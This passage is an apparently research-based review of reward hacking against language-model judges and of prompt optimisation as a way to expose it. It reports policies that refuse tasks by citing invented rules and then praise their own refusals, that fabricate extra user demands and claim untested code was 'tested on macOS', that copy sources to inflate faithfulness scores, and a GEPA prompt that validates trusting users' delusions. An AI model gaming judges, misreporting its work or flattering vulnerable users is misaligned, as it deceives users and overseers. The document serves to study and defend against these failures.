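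The other two datasets do not support the claim that blind criticism is worse than none. On HaluEval QA, blind criticism did about as much harm as the bare request. On GSM8K, the bare request was by far the worst option and made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread a list of requirements to find what it missed, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it changes correct answers. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because the bare request made the model revise every response, while the judge prompted a revision only when it found a fault.

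Judges that saw the task did not always give good feedback either. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the informed judge's feedback helped little on HaluEval QA and slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge, revision improved scores on all three benchmarks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. Feedback from the blind Haiku judge still lowered scores on IFEval and HaluEval QA, with a smaller and less certain loss on GSM8K.

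Whether criticism helped or harmed depended mainly on how often the complaints were true. On IFEval, the largest gain came from the program's list, which named only requirements that had failed. Passing on only the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10 points to 4. Kim's smaller audit found a similar pattern. TEDS rose after 11 of the 12 revisions that addressed a real error, and fell after 13 of the 16 that followed a complaint contradicting the reference. When Kim relabelled the complaints without seeing the first labels, the second figure weakened to 13 of 20. Before running a loop, a developer can measure how often the judge makes false complaints by giving it outputs known to be correct and counting the faults it reports.

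## Training models toward judges' criteria in creative writing and document-based answers

Unlike a revision loop, training stores any exploit in the model's weights, where it affects every later answer. In the mathematics experiments, checking against an answer key exposed these exploits. Stories, essays and general advice have no answer key, so researchers often check the trained model with a second, stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the same exploit earned undeservedly high scores from both the weaker and the stronger judge.

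### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

The experiment follows a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used for reward models, in which the scores of one large model, the gold-standard judge, define what counts as a good answer. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as this judge. It is an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and anyone can read its reasoning. It scored answers to a broad mix of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scored answers to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

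Some of the small judges learned to give a score without writing any reasoning. The others, the reasoning judges, first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning and score (distillation). They then practised scoring on their own for a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the gold-standard judge's score and ŝ is theirs. A judge that gave a 7 when the gold-standard judge gave a 9 received 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95. This practice mainly taught them to finish in the right format.

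Liu and colleagues then used the small judges to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) on about 117,000 other requests, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests. Its average score stands in for the true reward J, and the small judge's average score is the judge reward Ĵ.

### The expected score as a reward

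GRPO compares eight answers to the same request, and it learns nothing from them if the judge gives all eight the same whole number. To avoid such ties, Liu and colleagues rewarded the expected score,

s = Σ x · p(x),

where x runs over the possible scores from 0 to 9 and p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge is unsure about two answers:

| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Most likely score | Expected score |
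|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1 |
| Answer B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.6 + 3.5 + 3.2 = 7.3 |

The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected score ranks B higher.

The finer reward gives the policy more to learn from and more to exploit. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores, so if seven answers tie at 7.1 and B gets 7.3, B's lead counts as much as a two-point lead would. Training reinforces any phrase that makes the judge slightly more likely to give an 8, whether or not it improves the answer.

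### Invented rules and self-praise

Training against the direct judges led to overoptimisation, with the small judges' scores rising while the gold-standard judge's scores collapsed. The gold-standard judge also gave high scores to policies trained against the reasoning judges, but largely because those policies refused requests under invented rules and then praised their own refusals.

Most policies trained on direct judges eventually scored close to 9 out of 9 with the judge they trained on. A larger direct judge delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. With that judge, Liu and colleagues also added a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the Llama policy's original behaviour, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried stopped the exploitation.

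With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores went up. The gold-standard judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, which suggested to the researchers that the policies had learned an effective strategy. They identified the strategy by reading the answers.

One user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. After 1,100 steps of training with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama model replied that it could not write essays or other text "per platform policy" and offered help with other topics. It then wrote a line announcing the end of the response and added a note that the response had correctly refused the task. Below the note, it described a made-up policy that banned personal development plans, questions about habits and, specifically, texts of 350 words.

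The gold-standard judge gave this answer a 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real, called the refusal correct and concluded that there was no adversarial content. Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to check for text crafted to win a high score and to rate any such answer very poorly, because earlier trials had produced similar tricks. They rewrote the prompt several more times, with rules aimed at this exploit, and the judge still failed to detect it. The trained model used the strategy consistently across the 100 answers they inspected.

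A refusal may be an especially good way to disguise an empty answer. Judges can normally mark down an empty answer easily, but refusing is sometimes correct, and chat models are trained to refuse prohibited requests. A judge that accepts the claim that a request is prohibited may therefore reward an answer that contains nothing useful.

### The same policy on a public benchmark

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, instead of scoring them. The benchmark's requests also differ from those in the training data. The Llama policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time on the 250 creative-writing requests.

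That result placed a model with 8 billion parameters above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%), both leading models of 2025. The policy's exact score was 89.6% with the benchmark's adjustment for style and 85.6% without it. On 500 difficult requests, many about software and mathematics, it scored 39.1% against a stronger baseline, o3-mini. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, so an exploit that works on one judge does not always work on another. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to differences between the base models.

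Training with a judge that compared answers in pairs led to an even more effective exploit. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers that it beat, according to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. This took about six times as much computing time, so the researchers trained only the Llama policy this way. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, almost level with o3. Without the style adjustment, its scores were 99.2% and 97.2%.

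In one published example, a user asked for a Python script that saves a picture from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script and followed it with what looked like a second copy of the user's request. This copy added demands for two exact headings, that exact script and the word "done" at the end. The policy then gave an answer that met them all. It also stated that the script had been "tested on macOS", although it could not run anything.

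For difficult requests, Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer before judging. GPT-4.1, the judge here, wrote an answer that met the invented demands and reproduced the policy's script. It then marked down o3-mini's answer, a script with explanations and usage instructions, for lacking the headings and not ending in "done". Seeing an answer had swayed Zhou's judge too, which recomputed answers itself, but here the text under review also changed how the judge interpreted the question.

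Creative-writing exploits can be much cruder. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models that were trained on their own verdicts and began to insert stray symbols and foreign words. In one story, a string of punctuation marks replaced the length of time that a reporter "had covered small-town oddities for". Training on rubric scores also made Qwen3-4B slightly more repetitive, raising its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. A method that combined pairwise comparisons with a planned order of training lowered the score to 7.5. Pairwise comparison alone is unlikely to be a reliable defence, given what the Llama policy learned from it.

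### Why agreement on a test set did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table compares these alpha values with the gold-standard judge's later evaluations of the policies.

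| Small judge | Agreement | Gold-standard judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, practice but no distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell, more severely than with medium reasoning |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average than with long reasoning |
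| Reasoning, 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

Policies trained against the direct 14B judge collapsed, even though that judge agreed with the gold-standard judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did. Training against three judges with agreement of about 86 led to three different outcomes.

The test answers came from ordinary language models, and probably few of them were refusals that cited made-up rules. As in the worked example of best-of-n selection, an error too rare to affect the test result could still determine what the optimisation produced.

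Even a small judge that matched gpt-oss-120b's score on every possible text would have given the refusals a 9, because gpt-oss-120b did.

The policies that the gold-standard judge scored highest were all trained with small judges that had learned to imitate its long reasoning. A judge that learns another's reasoning may also learn its mistakes, so that an exploit that works on the copy also works on the original. Consistent with this explanation, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only a little when Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without training it to imitate gpt-oss-120b.

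Imitation of gpt-oss-120b does not directly explain why GPT-4.1 also accepted the exploits, although both models come from OpenAI and may share some weaknesses. Another possibility is that long reasoning protected the small judges from simple tricks, so the policies had to find one strong enough to fool larger models too. The slow progress before step 700 would fit this explanation. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not separate them.

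The Llama policy trained against a judge half its size, so its success does not show whether a judge's accuracy matters more than its capability relative to the policy. But the exploit it learned against that judge also worked on gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times larger than the policy.

### Why rubrics did not rescue the direct judges

Rubrics improved a direct judge's agreement in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the policies still exploited the judge. A rubric lists what to look for in each answer, so it might give a direct judge some of the benefit of reasoning. The gold-standard judge wrote one for every request, and the 14B direct judge received it both in training and when scoring the policies. Rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3-14B and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the version trained on the gold-standard judge's scores.

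The gold-standard judge wrote these rubrics from the request and the general scoring rules, which included the warning about text crafted to win a high score. It saw no answers, so the rubrics could not describe the tricks a policy would discover hundreds of steps later. The judge still had to turn the whole list into one number without writing anything down.

When a rubric-based reward adds up points for separate criteria, a model can make up for an unsuitable answer by mentioning more things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used a reward of this kind to train models to give medical advice. Their answers' coverage of relevant content rose by 5 points, while their appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The pattern held for both model sizes and in every run.

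*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. In medicine and science, weak judges gave credit that a panel of three stronger judges refused, often for answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion. A better judge can correct these mistakes but can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Even strong judges following the rubrics sometimes preferred answers that judges without a rubric rated worse overall.

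Self-praise has a more specific remedy. Policies in *OPD Before RL* (2026) also learned to claim that their answers were correct or met the rubric, and the judge could give these claims high scores. The researchers had Qwen3-32B regrade the suspicious answers, telling it to give no credit for such claims and to quote the passage that satisfied each criterion about content. They removed the credit for a criterion if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The same rule would probably catch the refusal to write about habits, since it contains no passage on habits to quote. But the rule requires criteria about content, and Liu and colleagues' judges gave only an overall score.

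### A stronger judge as a stand-in for the truth

gpt-oss-120b seemed to be a good independent check because no policy trained on its scores, it was more than eight times the size of the largest small judge, and it reasoned at length before scoring. The policies trained on the best reasoning judges did not meet the formal definition of overoptimisation, because the estimate of J rose together with Ĵ. A team that looked only at these two curves, and perhaps at Arena-Hard, would have reported a major success.

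This is a problem for Brown-Cohen and Kenton's proposal to use a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the true score. When Zhou's larger judge shared the smaller one's errors, the errors could be detected by checking against an answer key. Researchers without a key would need another way to detect them.

A second judge is more informative when it disagrees with the first, because agreement may reflect only a shared weakness. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different model families compared the medical answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in nearly all of them. There is no particular reason why training against one judge would make answers less appealing to others, so the most likely explanation is that the answers got worse, although the judges could also have different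 tastes.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a judge from the same family as the one used in training detected the decline but understated it, so an unrelated second judge may be a better check. GPT-4.1's verdicts on the Llama policies do not test this, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company.

Liu and colleagues detected the exploit by reading answers, which worked because anyone would notice a refusal to write an essay about habits. A few dozen answers would have been enough. Reading would be much slower and less reliable for detecting a subtle fault, such as confident medical advice that is slightly wrong. To make judges more robust, the researchers suggest training them on adversarial examples, updating their prompts and rubrics as exploits appear, and combining several judges.

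### Rewarding overlap with the source

Answers to questions about documents seem easier to judge, because the judge can compare them with the source. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a model answers from them. Reference-free judges for these systems often score faithfulness, meaning whether the passages support the answer's claims. Calling a judge for every training answer is expensive, so a developer may use a cheaper measure that resembles the judge's criterion.

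In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models on simple measures of word overlap that imitated the judges' criteria, never on a judge's score. The result shows whether a judge would notice when training on a similar measure goes wrong, but it is not judge exploitation in the strict sense, where a policy learns from the judge's own mistakes.

The models learned to copy the source text. Suppose a user asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the passage reports that pressure fell by 2 points in a trial of 200 patients, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that repeats the passage word for word gets a very high overlap score. A faithfulness judge should find no unsupported claims either, since every word comes from the source. But the copied passage doesn't answer the user's yes-or-no question.

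On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, the policies trained with the pipeline's own training program averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 before training. Nagori counted only answers that the model stated itself, so copying a passage that implied the right answer did not count as correct. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74. With only twelve policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9.

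The drop from 0.51 to 0.21 occurred where copied text replaced an answer. When a policy gave its answer before the copied text, the answer was as good as before, and the only drawback for the user was the extra text. The drop therefore does not mean that the models had lost their medical knowledge.

Sahoo and Shenk, in *Better Call Reward*, found a similar effect in law. They trained Qwen3-8B to produce more citations, more legal jargon and longer responses, then gave it 320 yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy among the usable answers rose from 56% to 66%, but the second figure is based on only about 35 answers, so the improvement could easily be chance.

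Some of Nagori's policies gamed the reward in another way that did not affect their accuracy. They echoed the question in a marked part of the output, which presumably raised the overlap between question and answer. A developer who finds a policy gaming its reward therefore still needs to measure the harm, since the drawbacks of removing a harmless habit may outweigh the benefits.

### A penalty that increased copying

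Developers often respond to gaming by adding a penalty. Nagori tested a capped penalty for bad formatting. The experiment covered all four combinations of training with or without the penalty and with or without a cleaning step, using the same six random seeds for each. The copy rate was 0.27 with the cleaning step alone and 0.99 with the penalty.

One possible reason is that text from a published paper is already well formed. By copying it, a model avoids the formatting errors it might make in its own sentences and also earns the overlap reward. Whatever the cause, penalising one exploit can encourage another, and a developer who checked only the formatting would have concluded that the fix had worked.

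The copying appeared in three model families, on more than one set of questions, including a general-knowledge benchmark, and with every tested weighting of the reward for overlap with the source. It also occurred for every paper in a test limited to work published after the models' training data ended, so the models must have copied from the passages they were given rather than recited memorised text.

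The judge's average score could also hide the problem by leaving out answers that the judge failed to score. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used judging method, returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original models' answers to the same questions. Suppose it returns no score for 35% of answers and averages 0.95 on the rest. If the unscored answers all deserve a zero, the true average is 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.62. Reporting the share of unscored answers beside the average would reveal this problem.

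### Whether a real judge would also reward copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) suggests that Nagori's models would still have had an incentive to copy if they had trained on a faithfulness judge instead of word counts. The study sampled eight answers to each question from several untrained models, on four collections of questions, and scored how well the sources supported each answer. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more scored higher, for every model and every collection. Copying is a safe way to score well because sources rarely contradict sentences taken directly from them.

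GRPO makes this harder to correct because it gives one reward to the whole answer, so a copied sentence in a good answer gets the same encouragement as the model's own well-supported sentences. Of the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it made 75.5% of the well-supported original ones more likely, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. The paper proposes rewarding sentences individually, with credit only for those that the model wrote itself and the sources support. In its example of an answer with one sentence of each kind, GRPO encourages all three equally, while the new method encourages the original, supported sentence and discourages the other two.

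Partial credit remains a danger even when answers are compared with a correct reference instead of the source. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on F1, which gives partial credit for matching words. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers could see this decline because they knew the right answers and could count exact matches, but F1 alone would have shown no change.

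## Reading the exploit in an optimised prompt

Liu and colleagues had to read their policies' answers to discover the refusal trick, because training stores what a model learns in billions of numbers that nobody can read. A prompt optimiser stores what it learns in a prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (February 2026), a paper from the MATS mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, Biddulph and Carroll propose using this difference. They argue that GEPA can exploit the reward only by writing an instruction to cheat, which a person can then read and delete. They call such methods "legible learning".

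The more common way to look for exploits is to read a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. Some models answer without one, and others may drift into reasoning that people can't understand. Each trace covers a single task, so an exploit that appears only on rare inputs can go unnoticed for a long time. Even someone who spots an exploit in a trace can't directly edit it out of the weights.

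A model also doesn't need to write down a decision that requires no reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with hints that gave away the answer. A much larger model monitoring the traces missed the exploit when the hint was simply the answer, such as 12, but caught it when the hint was a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3, presumably because the calculation appeared in the trace. The Qwen model learned more slowly from the complicated hints but ended with nearly full reward in every version.

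### Three settings with known flaws

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built three settings with exploitable rewards, and chose exploits that a model can use without writing out any reasoning.

The first uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Half of the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a fake grading script. The model receives a reward for following the hint if there is one, and for answering correctly otherwise.

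In the second, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. The model sees "memories" of each user's conversations, which show whether the user tends to follow AI advice without question. It earns reward for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users, but not with those of sceptical users. Training on real users' feedback could create a similar incentive, because a trusting user may reward flattery that a sceptical one would reject.

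The third setting most resembles the other cases in which a judge gives the score. The model builds a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair comes from a familiar phrase, such as ROCK → ROLL → DICE, from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". It must also criticise its own chain. A language-model grader then reads the chain and the criticism. If the model admits a flaw, the grader can reject a link it would otherwise have accepted.

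Suppose a chain has three sound links and one weak one, and the reward is the share of links that the grader accepts. The grader always accepts the sound links. It accepts the weak one 20% of the time if the response points out the weakness and 70% of the time if the response vouches for the link. The honest response scores (3 + 0.2)/4 = 0.80 on average and the confident one scores (3 + 0.7)/4 = 0.925, although the chain is the same and should score 0.75. Replacing the weak link with a sound one would raise the score to 1.0, but that requires finding a better word each time, whereas a single instruction to sound confident raises the reward on every chain that has a weak link.

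In the final version of the task, the user's instruction is to give as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. A model that follows it has to object even to "rock and roll", which could lower its reward on a perfect chain. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained added notes praising their own work. In both cases, the judge treated the model's opinion of its answer as evidence about the answer.

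### The flattery prompt

GEPA's prompt for the second setting begins with instructions on how to "maximize reward". The model must scan the user's memories to "determine the reality" and then answer according to one of two plans.

| | "The Skeptic" | "The Believer" |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the memories | Consults doctors, lawyers or union representatives; cross-checks facts | Follows advice as it stands, without review; rejects outside consultation |
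| Stance | Debunk: the suspicion is a delusion, a stress reaction or a cognitive error | Validate: the suspicion is objectively true |
| Support to cite | Psychology, neuroscience, stress, fatigue | Covert surveillance, embedded technology, quantum mechanics, energy |
| Example of advice | Seek therapy | Use encryption or shielding |

The prompt includes sample replies to a user who fears being tracked. The sceptic reads that there is no scientific evidence that the tiles are tracking anyone, and that a mental health professional could help. The believer reads that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that signal-blocking pouches are a sensible precaution. The believer's reply also includes the sentence "You are not paranoid."

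Under this prompt, the model decides what is true from the user's habits and has no instruction to consider whether the suspicion is correct. Someone who had never seen the reward function could work out what it rewards from this prompt, and would immediately know that the prompt was unacceptable.

Much of the prompt is less revealing and concerns style, including rules about bold type, paragraph length and the wording of the greeting. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes instructions that add nothing to the reward. The shortened prompt keeps the two types of user and the evidence to cite for each, and drops most of the rest. This helps reviewers, because optimised prompts tend to grow. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) found that a version of GEPA roughly doubled the length of prompts for science and algebra problems.

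### Prompts compared with reasoning traces

Biddulph and Carroll compared models running on GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the reward about as often. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' reasoning traces mentioned it. Prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it in "a significant majority of cases". In all three settings, the trained models' traces mentioned it less consistently.

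In the flattery setting, the trained models' traces only sometimes showed that the model did not believe the user's delusion, and very rarely showed that the user's level of trust had decided the answer. A reviewer reading a few traces might conclude that the model was too agreeable without learning which users it was misleading. With GEPA's prompt, the strategy was clear in the model's traces as well as in the prompt, as one would expect when the model is given the strategy as instructions.

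The comparison favours prompts, because the researchers selected exploits that need no written reasoning. They acknowledge that cheating on programming tasks usually shows up in traces, since it takes planning. The result therefore supports reading prompts where traces are weakest, such as ordinary conversation, but is little evidence of which source is better for software. Although a significant majority of the prompts revealed the exploit, some caused frequent exploitation without describing it, and a reviewer who relied on reading would have passed them.

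### Removing the exploit

Sanitisation means deleting the exploitative instructions from an optimised prompt and keeping the rest. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model for this, but each run produces only one prompt, so a person could do it carefully by hand. Sanitisation generally lowered the reward that GEPA had been optimising, raised the true reward and made the model exploit the flaw less often. The prompts had therefore contained useful advice as well as the exploit, and sanitisation preserved that advice.

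The shortened flattery prompt illustrates the result. After sanitisation, it tells the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. Every user now gets the treatment that sceptics got before. In this setting that is mostly right, because all the users bring up false or speculative ideas. A user whose employer really had hidden trackers in staff badges would get the same answer, and it would be wrong. Sanitisation removed the instruction to deceive, but the prompt still fits the narrow range of questions on which GEPA developed it, which a reader can also see from the prompt.

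Sanitisation lowers the score, which causes a problem in a running loop. PROCTOR, the system Wahi built, reverses any edit that lowers the result on the test suite, so it would put the exploit back. Sanitisation therefore has to come after the last round of optimisation, and a further round against the same reward could easily rediscover the exploit.

Repairing the reward is more durable, and Biddulph and Carroll suggest using optimised prompts to find what needs repair. A prompt that tells the model to follow hints shows that the developer should remove stray hints from the training data. One that tells it to praise its word chains shows that the grader should see only the chain. Either repair would also protect models later trained on the same task. The prompts can also reveal harmless features of a reward. Many prompts for the flattery setting recommended sending sceptical users to mental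 health professionals, which matched a criterion in the reward function about suggesting "talking to a human".

### What an optimised prompt can leave out

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as training did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, and GEPA makes a few large changes, whereas training makes many small ones. Showing GEPA sample responses from a trained model narrowed the gap, even when the samples left out the model's reasoning. This also offers a way to study a trained model, because it turns part of what the model learned into a readable prompt. But the prompt doesn't capture everything the model learned, and what it misses could include an exploit.

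*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares how well training and prompt search find loopholes in regulations. On historical regulations, training found 61% of the known loopholes and an evolutionary prompt search found 53%. On two sets of invented regulations with planted loopholes, prompt search found about as many as training in one set (52% for both) and more in the other (59% against 52%). But the best model trained on the historical regulations scored more than 15 points higher on the invented ones than models trained directly on them, which would put it ahead of prompt search there too. The absence of an exploit in an optimised prompt is therefore only weak evidence that training on the same reward would be safe.

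An optimised prompt may also leave out an exploit that the model already uses, because spelling it out would not raise the reward. Biddulph and Carroll found this out by accident. An earlier version of their word-chain task asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was. Even before optimisation, the model often wrote no self-criticism and so avoided the penalty for admitting flaws without being told to. They fixed this by requiring a list of objections to every phrase. They conclude that measuring whether a reward encourages cheating may require a model that doesn't already cheat.

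That condition would often not hold in practice. In Zhou's main experiment with grade-school mathematics, most of the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy existed before self-play began. Gozel's proposer wrote programs with the faulty interval rule from the start, without being prompted to. Reading an optimised prompt can reveal what optimisation added, but most of the judge's errors in these cases were there before optimisation.

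In a few cases, the sanitising model deleted the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still caused some reward exploitation, though less than the full prompt had. An instruction to use jargon such as "Neurological", "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID" tended to make the prompted model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In the multiple-choice setting, describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. Sample replies that demonstrated the exploit had a similar effect.

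Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could notice odd phrases like these. That seems likely for the list of jargon, which is strange advice for answering a worried user. Other wording can permit an exploit without sounding odd. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a prompt, written by researchers, that never mentions cheating but makes passing the grading script the only goal and reduces the task description to "a guide".

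*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) showed that text unintelligible to people can often replace an ordinary prompt and produce similar behaviour. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them in ordinary English. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely uninterpretable prompt, and they don't expect it to unless someone trains the proposer to write that way. But a clearly written prompt can still have an effect that no reader would predict. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score, GEPA found that trivia about honey and dolphins could ruin a model's results on a mathematics competition. Wahi also distinguishes readable text from transparent behaviour, and argues that reviewing an edit to a prompt cannot replace testing what the edit does.

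### Exploits that look like good advice

The exploits in all three settings are easy to recognise once written down, because it takes no expert knowledge to object to a prompt that recommends deceiving trusting people, copying answers from a script or hiding flaws. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they could measure the true reward to confirm that a deletion had helped. A reviewer would have neither advantage on an unverifiable task.

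*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an exploit that would be much harder to recognise. The project trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400 of one run, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer. That is about 6% of all answers, so the model was roughly as accurate as before. It had learned a style of headings, bullet points, bold type and a "Key context:" label that the judge accepted almost regardless of content. The other models and reward mixtures in the project behaved normally.

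This model learned the style through training. If a prompt optimiser had found it, the prompt would have included instructions to use headings, bullet points and a line of key context, and most reviewers would have approved them as a sensible house style. A reviewer could also read the contract-review prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary without recognising the exploit, because asking for standard legal terms sounds like good drafting.

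Exploits are even harder to recognise in prompts for specialist tasks. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, the algebra prompts came to include advice on when to use Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factorised, and the science prompts mentioned counting loops in quantum field theory. A reviewer without the relevant training can't tell whether such advice is sound or merely impresses a judge. Pandey and colleagues used software and an answer key to check the results. The algebra prompt raised accuracy from 91.7% to 100% on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used for the optimisation, but made no difference on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers conclude that such prompts rely on habits peculiar to one model. If so, a reviewer also has to know which model will read the prompt. However, all their percentages fit a test of only 36 problems, in which case DeepSeek gained three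 problems and GPT-5.4 mini gained four.

Repeated review could make exploits harder to see. If a developer rejects every prompt with a visible exploit and lets the loop continue, the surviving prompts will either be clean or contain exploits the developer does not recognise. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* similarly reports that when researchers kept closing loopholes during training, the models learned to exploit the rules in what the paper calls "the dialect of compliance".

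A direct test of reviewers would give them optimised prompts, some from flawed rewards and some from sound ones, without telling them which were which. The prompts from sound rewards would show how often reviewers raise false alarms, which matter because a cautious reviewer could delete much of what the optimiser had usefully learned. When Singhal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for prompt hacking, it raised false alarms on unoptimised prompts. The score alone would not reveal this mistake, because it can fall whether a reviewer deletes an exploit or good advice.

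A developer can still learn something by deleting one instruction at a time, rerunning the prompt and seeing how far the judge's score falls. If removing a request for headings cut judged accuracy on factual questions from 95% to 5%, the judge would have to be at fault, because headings cannot supply facts. The method would be less useful for an essay or a legal summary, where better organisation might deserve a higher mark. Experts would then have to compare answers written with and without the instruction, but only for the few instructions the score depends on.
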